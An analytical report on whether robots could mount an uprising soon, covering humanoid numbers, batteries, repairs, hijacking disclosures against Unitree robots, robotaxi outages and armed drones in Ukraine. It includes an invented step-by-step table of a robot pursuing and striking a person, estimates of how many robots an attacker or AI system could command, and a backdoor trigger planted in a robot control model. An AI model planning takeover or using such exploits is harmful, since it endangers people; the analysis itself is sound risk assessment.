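Mistakes matter more when each step depends on the one before. If a job has 20 steps and a robot has a 99% chance of completing each, it will finish the job about 82% of the time (0.99 to the 20th power). At 96% per step, the figure falls to 44%. To finish 99% of such jobs, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step.

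These calculations assume that a mistake ends the job, but a robot can often notice a mistake and try again, for example by picking up another bracket after dropping one. If the second attempt were as likely to work as the first, one retry at each step would raise the 96% robot's chance of finishing the job from 44% to about 97%. According to Google DeepMind, Apollo 2 corrected some of its own mistakes in the Mercedes-Benz trial. Some mistakes, such as falling down a flight of stairs, may not allow a second attempt.

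To see how this would work in an attack, suppose a humanoid chases someone who runs upstairs and locks themselves in an office. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and each one assumes that the robot has completed the steps above it.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Recognise the person and follow them | 95% |
| Open the unlocked front door | 90% |
| Climb the stairs without falling | 90% |
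| Find the person again after losing sight of them | 80% |
| Open a door with a round knob | 70% |
| Cross a cluttered room | 90% |
| Get through the locked office door | 20% |
| Reach the person and strike them | 90% |

The robot would succeed about 7% of the time. Without the lock, it would succeed 35% of the time, even though it is fairly good at every other step. If engineers improved its walking and vision until every step except the lock had a 99% chance of success, the robot would still fail more than four times in five.

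More robots would help with only some of the obstacles. If one stumbled on the stairs, another might not, but ten identical robots could all fail at the same lock if none had the strength or tools to get through it. A heavy machine might break a flimsy door without needing dexterity, so 20% could be far too low for an ordinary office and too high for a steel door.

Each failed attempt by the robot gives the person in the office more time to call for help. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, so each command reaches the robot after a delay. The delay hardly matters when the robot is sorting brackets, but it could matter a great deal in a chase. Google does have a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, though.

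### Hurting people takes less skill than helping them

Stairs and locked doors can protect someone whom a robot has to pursue from a distance, but not someone already standing beside it. The robot would not need good hands to injure that person, because a heavy limb moving fast can break an arm. It would need them to help an elderly person out of bed, which requires a grip firm enough to lift them but gentle enough not to bruise them.

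Humanoid robots can injure people by accident. Brooks explains that when a humanoid starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into its legs to keep it upright. Normally the legs push that energy into the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can swing freely and hit whatever is nearby with a lot of force.

Size makes this much worse. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates it needs at least eight times as much energy to move in the same way. It also falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy from gravity alone. People who feel safe beside a half-sized humanoid at a trade fair may therefore badly underestimate the danger of a full-sized one.

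Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. Replying to a reader under his essay, he said he had been much too close when a humanoid called Digit fell a few years earlier, and had not dared to go near a walking one since. Three metres would not be enough at racing speed. The half-marathon winner averaged about 25 kilometres an hour, which gave it as much kinetic energy as if it had fallen two and a half metres. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026) described an Honor robot that could not stop in time and ran into the safety barrier.

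So clumsy robots can still injure people. Their clumsiness would mainly make it harder to reach people who are avoiding them and to keep going after hurting someone, since they would have to get up, recharge, clear jammed joints and replace broken parts. The robot runners in Beijing needed people to pick them up after a crash, and rebellious robots could not count on that help. An attack by today's humanoids would probably be worst in its first few minutes and then fade, much as Munroe imagined with cars and drones.

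How much this protects people depends on where the robots are when the attack starts. Robots behind a barrier in a factory can reach almost nobody. Brooks expects regulators to keep walking humanoids away from people until someone builds a much safer kind. Developers are working on one. Parada said in July that Google's system could bring a robot to a safe stop when someone came too close, and Google reported in November that safe completion of tasks with people nearby had risen by 43%. These features should reduce accidents, but people who fear an uprising have in mind robots that would ignore such safeguards.

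Better hands would increase the danger because a dexterous robot could open more doors by itself and people would have more reason to let it in. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds and hand out cups of coffee. Those robots would already be in the bedrooms, so they would not have to chase anyone through the building.

### How the forecasts have held up

In 2018, Krüger and Dolriis, two roboticists at the University of Southern Denmark, predicted in *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world* that robots would remain clearly recognisable as machines for at least two decades. Their reasons included robots' clumsy hands, their poor sense of touch and the difficulty of controlling even a good hand. They also thought that robots could understand speech and recognise objects well only in fairly controlled surroundings, and that people might choose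 not to build dangerous human-like robots.

Eight years later, their forecast has 12 years left. They were right about hands and touch, which are still the main obstacles. They underestimated robots' progress in understanding instructions, since a person can now ask Apollo 2 in ordinary words to put a watering can away. The hope that people might hold back has proved the least realistic so far, since more than 100 companies now make humanoids, according to Goldberg. Robots have improved most visibly at walking, which was not among their five reasons.

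They ended by telling readers to "stand down from any fear of a robot uprising in the near future". That doesn't quite follow from their forecast. A robot can hurt people without resembling them, and the machines that worried Munroe most, cars and drones, look nothing like us. Their case better supports the claim that robots could not run a society after defeating it, because that would take many skilled hands.

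Some people in the industry have quickly shortened their estimates of when robots will become part of daily life. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who says that three years ago he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime". A year later he would have said about ten years, and he now expects it in five to ten.

Tan is describing his past opinions from memory, and he works for a company that hopes to sell the software for these robots. His estimate has also changed less since 2024 than it seems to have. Ten years from 2024 is 2034, which falls within his latest range of five to ten years from 2026, or 2031 to 2036. He changed his mind much more between 2023 and 2024, when he went from doubting that he would live to see such robots to expecting them within about a decade.

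Even the early end of Tan's range falls about two years after the near-term period ends in December 2029. He was also talking about robots that are useful around the house, a lower standard than robots that could fight people and keep themselves running. But Tan went from "not in my lifetime" to a decade within a year, and he could change his estimate again. The robots that ran well in April 2026 had mostly failed to finish the same race a year earlier.

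## How many robots exist, how long they run and who keeps them working

Even if robots could handle stairs and doors as well as people do, an uprising would need a great many of them. They would also have to stay charged and working without help from the people they were attacking.

### Arms and humanoids

Most of the serious robots are in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, has compiled statistics on them for three decades. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reported in September 2026 that about five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. There is now about one for every 1,700 people. About two million of them are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

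These five million robots would be poorly suited to an uprising. IFR's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator, which in practice usually means a mechanical arm fixed in place, like the ones Munroe thought people could step away from. Such arms do jobs like painting cars and assembling circuit boards.

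Humanoids are much rarer. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 shipped in 2024, and they cite a projection of 82,000 for 2026 from Yano Research Institute, a Japanese market research company. That would be roughly one new humanoid for every 100,000 people on Earth, but the projection now looks too high. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) expected just over 50,000 for the year. In December, Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported Counterpoint's newer count of more than 38,000 in the first nine months, including 16,000 in the third quarter. Makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the fourth quarter to reach 82,000. If they only matched the third quarter, the year's total would be about 54,000, or one for every 150,000 people.

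Yano's later figures also make 82,000 hard to believe. In November, Yano Research Institute's *フィジカルAI世界市場に関する調査を実施（2026年）* (2026) forecast that makers would ship about 100,000 robots that use "physical AI", meaning AI that turns sensor readings into movement. That total covers seven categories, including humanoids, factory arms, drones and four-legged robots. If 82,000 of these robots were humanoids, the other six categories would total only about 18,000, though Yano may not count every humanoid as using physical AI.

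Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ by about a factor of three. IFR's first tally found about 7,000 sold, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* reported 16,000 installed, and Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) estimated that factories made more than 20,000. Part of the gap arises because IFR excludes consumer and military models and counts only robots that operate autonomously. Even the highest figure amounts to only about one humanoid for every 400,000 people, so the differences hardly affect the likelihood of an uprising.

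### Where the humanoids are

Ken Goldberg told Nautilus in May that humanoids were "being built, but they're not being deployed to do useful work". The figures mostly support him. Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, and the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, said in The Straits Times that carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant. According to Counterpoint Research, manufacturing and logistics together accounted for 18% of humanoid shipments, or about 4,000 robots, in the first half of 2026.

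But robots can be near people without doing a useful job. Service and guidance accounted for another 19% of shipments in that half-year. Vedomosti reported that AGIBOT, the largest maker, expected to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese chain of amusement parks by the end of 2026. *They're coming for our bodies* (Shah, 2026) mentions a humanoid that kicked a child in the stomach at an amusement park in China. Goldberg's point is good evidence that today's humanoids could not run an economy, but weaker evidence of how many people they could reach.

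Many humanoid robots are small enough that an adult could probably push one over. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) describes entry-level models as 120 to 140 centimetres tall and 30 to 40 kilograms, about the size of a ten-year-old child.

### How long a charge lasts

A robot's running time is its battery capacity divided by the power it draws. In 2022 Tesla said a prototype of its humanoid, Optimus, had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery and drew about 500 watts when walking briskly and 100 watts when sitting. Other makers publish the battery capacity and running time, so the average power draw in their rows below is calculated from those figures.

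| Robot | Battery | Running time | Average power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 0.42 kWh | about 2 hours | 210 watts |
| 1X Neo | 0.84 kWh | about 4 hours | 210 watts |
| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | about 5 hours | 460 watts |
| Optimus prototype, walking | 2.3 kWh | 4.6 hours | 500 watts |
| Optimus prototype, sitting | 2.3 kWh | 23 hours | 100 watts |

Makers have a reason to quote running times under favourable conditions. Future Markets' *The Global Humanoid Robots Market 2026-2036* puts continuous operation at only two to four hours under industrial workloads. The gain from a larger battery would be limited, because the robot would use more power to carry it. Even without that extra power, walking for 24 hours at 500 watts takes 12 kWh, and a battery pack of that size would weigh about 60 kilograms, as much as some full-size humanoids.

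Two hours is still enough time for a robot to hurt people in the same room. It could also sit still for most of a day before attacking. Battery life would matter more afterwards, when the robots had to chase people who had fled or hold a building against people trying to retake it.

Engineers have partly solved the problem of recharging. In July 2025 the Chinese maker UBTECH showed its Walker S2 robot changing its own battery in about three minutes. If a pack lasts two hours and takes 90 minutes to charge, one spare per robot would let a fleet work around the clock without human help, as long as the charging station had electricity.

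People could cut that electricity. A robot with one full spare battery would then have about four hours of work left. It could still charge from a large electric car, which holds about 75 kWh, enough to fill a 2.3 kWh battery more than 30 times. Roughly seven ordinary solar panels could supply the 12 kWh a day that one robot would use running nonstop. But the robot would need the right connector and time to plug itself in, and it would have to get past people who knew what it was looking for. Blacking out a whole city would also stop lifts, water pumps and eventually hospital generators, so people would do better to disconnect only the charging stations.

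### Repairs and spare parts

Robots also break down, but makers seldom say how often. Interact Analysis lists "inadequate hardware endurance" among the reasons companies are not using humanoids on a large scale. Figure, an American company, came closest to publishing a failure rate in November 2025, when it described a trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, but it did not give one. Its robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. The forearm failed most often, because it packs motors and moving cables into a small space.

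If a humanoid broke down once every 500 working hours on average, and the risk was constant, half the fleet would be out of action after about 350 hours without repairs, or just over two weeks of non-stop work. For half the fleet to last a year of non-stop work without repairs, the average time between breakdowns would have to rise to about 12,600 hours.

Most of today's robots lack the dexterity to repair each other, and they would also need parts. Future Markets reports that hands make up 31% of the cost of a humanoid's materials, more than any other component, and that precision screws, bearings and actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) are hard to obtain in quantity. These parts are scarce even with human industry working to supply them. A rebellious fleet could strip broken machines for parts, but it would shrink with each round of repairs.

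Building new robots would be harder still. Each needs motors, sensors, batteries and chips from separate industries, and the most advanced chips come from a handful of plants whose equipment needs constant attention from specialists. Industrial arms do some of the work in such factories, but people repair the arms. An uprising would lose its suppliers on the first day unless the machines could threaten or pay people to keep working.

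### An estimate of the usable fleet

The number of humanoids that could take part in a sudden attack is roughly

usable robots = stock × share charged × share reachable × share near people

where "charged" means ready to move, and "reachable" means that a single AI system or attacker could command them over a network. If Rachman and colleagues' count for 2024, Mreža's for 2025 and the 54,000 for 2026 are about right, and if none has been scrapped, the stock at the end of 2026 is about 70,000.

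Nobody has measured the three shares, so the values here are assumptions. The range for "reachable" is based partly on shipments. AGIBOT and Unitree together made 55% of the humanoids shipped in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti, so an attacker who controlled both companies' software updates might reach more than half the fleet. An attacker who broke into a small maker might reach 2%.

| Factor | Middle value | Range | Usable robots across that range |
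|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 70,000 | 40,000 to 90,000 | 1,200 to 2,700 |
| Share charged | 30% | 10% to 60% | 700 to 4,200 |
| Share reachable | 20% | 2% to 60% | 210 to 6,300 |
| Share near people | 50% | 20% to 80% | 840 to 3,360 |

With every factor at its middle value, 2,100 robots could take part, or one for every four million people. If they were all in one city of a million people, there would be about as many of them as police officers. The estimate falls to 16 robots with every factor at its lowest value and rises to about 26,000 with every factor at its highest. The middle estimate may be somewhat low because the shares are not independent. For example, a robot entertaining a crowd is both charged and near people.

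Network access affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 30, while the dispute over how many humanoids exist changes it only about twofold. The small number of robots is therefore less reassuring than it may seem, and makers are adding more every month. The share that one attacker could command depends on security decisions that few buyers see.

The estimate leaves out cars and drones, which are more numerous and in some cases more dangerous. It also leaves out wheeled service robots. Companies bought about 199,000 of these in 2024 for transport, hospitality and cleaning, according to The Straits Times. Few of those robots could do much more than block a person's path.

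### How fast the numbers could grow

Humanoid shipments rose more than sixfold in 2025 and may have more than tripled in 2026. Some forecasts were far too low. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) predicted that 1,000 would ship in 2025. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 a year by 2030, but makers shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

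Makers plan to build many more robots. Counterpoint Research reports that UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for Walker S robots from between 2,000 and 3,000 to 5,000. According to Shah, Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to make Optimus robots, and Elon Musk hopes to build a million a year. Mreža reported that Tesla made nearly 5% of the humanoids installed in 2025. That is fewer than 800, so Musk hopes for more than a thousandfold increase.

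Forecasts for 2030 are a little more modest. Bank of America expects 1.2 million shipments that year, though its forecast of 90,000 for 2026 looks even less likely than Yano's figure. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) published a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's annual shipments would reach 446,000 by 2030, and the bank had already raised its forecasts repeatedly. Longer-term forecasts are much higher. I-Connect007 reported a Berg Insight estimate of 26 million a year by 2040, and Shah cites a Morgan Stanley prediction of more than a billion humanoids worldwide by 2050.

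Rachman and colleagues call talk of millions or billions of robots "wildly speculative". To reach a billion by 2050, the number of robots would have to grow by about 49% a year for 24 years. It is growing faster than that now, but from a very small base, and laboratories and amusement parks will not keep tripling their orders indefinitely. Interact Analysis attributes the expansion in China mainly to government support and does not expect a commercial turning point until after 2032. Production would also be a problem, because if a humanoid lasted ten years, keeping a billion in use would take 100 million new ones a year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world now builds.

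Shah also describes a mathematical model in which humanoids outnumber people by 2083, but it assumes that robots can reproduce themselves. No such robot exists, and robots that could do this would already depend little on people to build and repair them.

### When this protection would end

The number of robots needed depends on what they would have to do. A few thousand could cause a massacre. To control people everywhere, they might need to be at least as numerous as an ordinary police force, which in many countries has two or three officers per 1,000 people. Two per 1,000 worldwide would be about 17 million usable robots. With the middle values for the three shares, only 3% of the stock is usable, so the total stock would have to be about 550 million humanoids. With the highest values, it would have to be about 58 million. The police ratio may be too low, because police can count on most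 people to obey them. Armies planning to occupy a hostile country have traditionally allowed about 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, ten times as many.

If shipments kept tripling every year, which is faster than any of these forecasts, the stock would reach about 2.2 million at the end of 2029, when the near-term period ends. On the middle values, about 65,000 of those robots would be usable. The stock would pass 58 million around the end of 2032, or in about 2043 on the slower path to a billion by 2050.

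To sustain an uprising, even a large number of robots would have to find their own electricity after people cut the power, and either run for thousands of hours between breakdowns or repair each other. Battery life hardly limits running time for robots that can swap their own batteries, as long as the power stays on. Repair is much further from being solved. If each robot in a fleet of 58 million broke down every 500 hours on average, the fleet would lose half its machines in the first two weeks of continuous fighting.

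## Hacked robots and armed drones

Robots that cannot repair themselves could not sustain an uprising, but they can still be dangerous when people look after them. Someone who hijacks a robot gets a machine that its owner has charged and maintained. An army has workshops, trucks and factories to support its drones. Hijackers and armies can both use machines to attack people today, though so far only armies have done it on a large scale.

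### Flaws in Unitree's robots

Much of the evidence on hijacking concerns Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the G1 humanoid, because its robots are cheap enough for security researchers to buy. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of several Unitree models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) described the exploit as the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. Makris and Finisterre said an infected robot could find and infect others nearby, "creating a robot botnet that spreads without user intervention".

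They did not report building such a botnet, and the proof-of-concept attack they published only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* pointed out that any real spread would depend on how owners had set up and updated their machines.

Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, and they said the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) had already reported in April that an apparent backdoor in an earlier Unitree robot dog, the Go1, let outsiders spy on customers around the world. Makris wondered whether Unitree was adding such flaws on purpose or through carelessness, and thought both equally bad.

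Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 also sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Yet they called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that others may be less secure.

A year later another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, found a new way to take over a G1 from nearby. He said this attack too could spread from robot to robot, but he tested it on only two machines in one room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). A G1 weighs about 40 kilograms, and Laflamme warned that an attacker could switch off the system that keeps it from bumping into people.

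This time Unitree responded much better. It repaired its cloud service before Laflamme published and paid him $5,000 for the two attacks he had reported. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that Unitree released new software for the robot itself on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked. The update protects only robots whose owners install it.

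### The punch in Shanghai

The most widely reported hijacking took place in autumn 2025 at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security company DARKNAVY took control of an internet-connected Unitree humanoid by talking to it, then used it to take over a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. On the researchers' command, a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025).

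The demonstration showed that keeping a robot offline does not always protect it. But the two robots were close together, the researchers had prepared the attack in advance, and the target was a stationary mannequin. A person also gave the order to punch.

In December Qu repeated the takeover for a reporter. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, wrote that the robot stopped obeying its controller after about a minute, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan said the team had taken control of a robot dog from another Chinese manufacturer, Deep Robotics, in only an hour.

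The three researchers gave a fuller account that month at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. They write in their summary, Chaos Computer Club's *Skynet Starter Kit*, that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree said it could fix another flaw, in the robot's radio control, only in its next generation of hardware. Owners of existing robots therefore cannot expect a complete fix. Unitree did set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Qiao found that Deep Robotics and some other competitors had not yet done so.

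### Would a botnet of robots follow?

Variety among devices helps protect the internet, but it protects robots less. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists two humanoids and two robot dogs, all made by Unitree, as vulnerable to the 2025 attack. Choosing a different Unitree model would not have helped. Another brand might have, but two makers ship more than half of all humanoids.

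A worm that spreads by Bluetooth would still be hard to spread widely, because it can reach only robots within a few tens of metres. For the worm to keep spreading, each infected robot would have to come near more than one uninfected robot, on average, before its owner noticed the problem. That could happen in a warehouse or a robot theme park, but not at a university with a single G1. A flaw in the manufacturer's cloud service is much more dangerous because an attacker could use it to reach robots at any distance.

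Two cases from 2026 show how many machines one such service can expose. A researcher found that the credentials from one Shark robot vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. In one day he saw replies linked to the command feature from about 674,000 vacuums, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., though he took control of only one, which he owned. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported a similar exposure at a maker of talking toy robots. Neither kind of robot could do a person much harm. A central service is also quick to repair. Shark's manufacturer, for example, fixed the flaw for every vacuum without customers having to do anything.

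heise reported that Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s and that an attacker could in theory coordinate thousands of them. The sales figure is hard to believe, since makers installed only about 16,000 humanoids of all brands in 2025. ZEUS News' *39C3, il kit di sviluppo per Skynet* (2026) gives 50,000 as the number of robots of every kind that Unitree says it has sold, which is more plausible.

ZEUS News also explains that the basic G1 has no autonomy, so a person has to steer it. Anyone who hijacked a thousand of them would need a thousand pilots or would have to make them all perform the same movement, and most would then have nobody within reach. AI agents might eventually replace the pilots, but the robots would still be clumsy and have small batteries.

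Owners could also switch the robots off, but this may be difficult. A hijacker can disable the remote control, as Qu did, and someone then has to reach a switch on the robot while it is throwing punches. A hijacking would be most dangerous where nobody was strong enough to push the robot over, such as in the bedroom of a frail person with a care robot.

Manufacturers repair flaws in robots less reliably than flaws in other software. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group of security researchers, published a database that includes 255 known flaws specific to robots. The group found evidence of a fix for only half of them, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously endanger people, but it did not base this on actual attacks. One unrepaired set of flaws affects the Vision 60, a robot dog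 that armed forces use. An attacker on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could use these flaws to steer it and lock out its operator.

Attackers can also compromise a robot through the AI model that controls it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who planted a hidden trigger in a model, so that one secret code word could make a robot dangerous. If several manufacturers used the same tampered model, switching from one to another would not protect a buyer.

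### Cars and robotaxis

A hijacked car could do far more harm than a hijacked humanoid robot. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour has about 200 times the kinetic energy of a 40-kilogram robot running at half that speed. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

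An attacker has also disabled many cars at once. In 2010 a dismissed employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to get into the dealership's system for disabling the cars of customers who missed payments. He stopped more than 100 cars from starting and set off their horns. The owners were stranded, but he could not drive the cars remotely.

Software already drives robotaxis, and each company runs its cars from a central service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Some were on an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides (Los Angeles Times, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, 2026). Some were stuck in their cars for nearly two hours (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage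 in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

Police blamed a system failure and reported no injuries. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) said that several other vehicles had rear-ended the stationary cars. It attributed the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a safety rule requiring the robotaxis to stop where they were. This explanation remains unconfirmed because Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

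Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* put Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, which would mean that roughly one in ten stopped. The Los Angeles Times put the fleet in the hundreds, so the share may have been larger. A power cut in San Francisco had also stopped many of Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025.

China suspended new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan failure and lifted the suspension in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). Baidu's cars returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A draft national standard would require robotaxis to handle a lost connection safely without relying on remote staff.

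The Wuhan incident shows that one fault can stop many robotaxis at the same moment, even when they are miles apart, though nobody hijacked those cars. It is reassuring that they stopped, because an attacker who wanted to use robotaxis as weapons would have to make them drive. That would require control of their driving software or of the updates the company sends to it. Cutting a car's connection would not help once the attacker's software was on board.

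The number of these cars is rising quickly. Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites a report based on unnamed sources. That is far fewer than the ten million cars Munroe imagined moving on American roads, but a single company would run all 20,000.

Munroe also expected people inside the cars to use the steering wheel and brake. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) reports that Tesla had registered 1,302 robotaxis in Texas by 11 November, including 573 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Some of the registered cars may not be in service.

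### Europol's warning

In December 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a report on how robots and drones might affect crime and policing by 2035. It described hypothetical scenarios in which criminals hijack hospital robots and unemployed people attack the machines that replaced them.

The American Conservative mockingly described Europol as worried that robots would fight back against rioters, commit terrorism and groom children, and as wanting to arm the police with "robo freezer guns". It also mocked the idea that China's leader might use flaws in household robots to have Western customers murdered in their beds.

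Some of the mockery is fair. There is no evidence that robots would take revenge on rioters, and a police force that bought special guns to guard against this today would be wasting its money. But Europol was describing possible futures a decade away, and the magazine treated them as a request for immediate spending. It also exaggerated the GEEKCon demonstration by claiming that the hijacked robot made others attack their own dummies, while Fanatical Futurist's account mentions only one mannequin.

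A manufacturer that sends software updates to its robots can already change what they do, so it would not need a secret flaw to turn them against their owners. The same is true of an American carmaker that updates its cars' software. There is no evidence that any government has planned such an attack, and the researchers who found the flaws did not claim to have proved that Unitree added them deliberately.

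### When nobody gave the order

Robots have also injured people without anyone hijacking them. A study by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and most of the victims died when a robot moving under its own power struck them. The deaths averaged fewer than two a year, although American factories used hundreds of thousands of robots by the end of the period.

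Newer robots operate closer to the public. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured someone's foot at his company, and that a robot dog had slammed into children at a Beijing robotics conference in August 2025. At the same conference a year later, a humanoid lay on the floor thrashing its arms and legs while staff struggled to shut it down. It had lost contact with its remote control, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026), which found no sign that it had acted independently.

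A bystander could easily think a hacked robot was angry. A hijacking might also be hard to distinguish from a malfunction, because both can begin when a robot stops responding to its controller. Investigators would need records of the commands the robot received. If a hijacker could delete those records, an attack might be mistaken for an accident.

### Armed drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that machines can hurt people on a large scale. The most common weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the video through goggles and flies the drone into the target. Many of these drones cost a few hundred dollars.

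The United Nations Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine found that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, more than double the 2024 total. They caused nearly a quarter of all civilian deaths that the mission recorded. In the Kherson region, Russian drone pilots followed people on foot, in cars and at home, and a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the drone attacks on civilians there amounted to crimes against humanity.

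Drones have hurt far more soldiers than civilians. Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times in March 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025. If Kostenko's share held all year, drones accounted for about 290,000 of them. Both figures are rough, and Ukrainian officials have a reason to advertise their drones, but even half that number would be about 145,000 people.

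These drones can fly over most obstacles and enter a building through an open window, so they do not need to climb stairs or turn a doorknob. Durability hardly matters because they do not need to survive the attack.

Drones also far outnumber humanoid robots. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. That is more than 60 for every humanoid in the world at the end of 2026. Vladimir Putin said Russian factories made more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024.

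### What the drones do by themselves

In most attacks a person finds the target, decides to strike and steers the drone nearly all the way. Both armies have automated the end of the flight more than any other part of the attack. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if the radio link fails.

This makes a large difference because radio jamming is worst close to the target. In a March 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such software raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Jamming therefore gives both armies a strong reason to automate more, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can complete the attack alone.

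Small drone swarms have also reached the battlefield. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. Soldiers choose the target area and authorise the attack, and the drones then coordinate with each other when each will drop its bomb. A typical group had three drones, and the largest tested had 25.

It is disputed whether a drone has ever chosen and killed a person entirely by itself. In 2021 a UN panel reported that fighters in Libya had used Turkish drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones were operating without a link when they attacked, or that they killed anyone. Software that can follow a marked vehicle can also search for one, so technology is not the main obstacle to such attacks. Armies hold back partly because the software might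 pick the wrong target, and their own soldiers are often nearby.

### Range, ammunition, jamming and supply

Most FPV drones can fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, so nearly all of their victims have been close to the front. Ukraine got around this limit on 1 June 2025, when it attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones it had smuggled across the country in trucks. The operation took a year and a half to prepare, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot.

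Larger drones can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, but they are easier to stop. Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys on one night in September 2025, and Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or jammed over 90% of them.

An FPV drone carries one small charge and destroys itself when it hits. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, reported in February 2025 that between 60% and 80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. If Ukraine had caused those 290,000 casualties with all 4.5 million FPV drones it planned to buy in 2025, it would have used about 15 drones per casualty.

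Some newer drones trail a thin optical cable, so no radio signal can jam them. The weight of the spool reduces the amount of explosives they can carry, and the cable can snag or break.

Armed drones also depend on supply chains and soldiers. Ukraine and Russia both rely heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets, and at the rate they use drones, an army that stopped receiving new ones would run out within weeks. Soldiers also attach the explosive to each drone shortly before launch.

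### Talks on autonomous weapons

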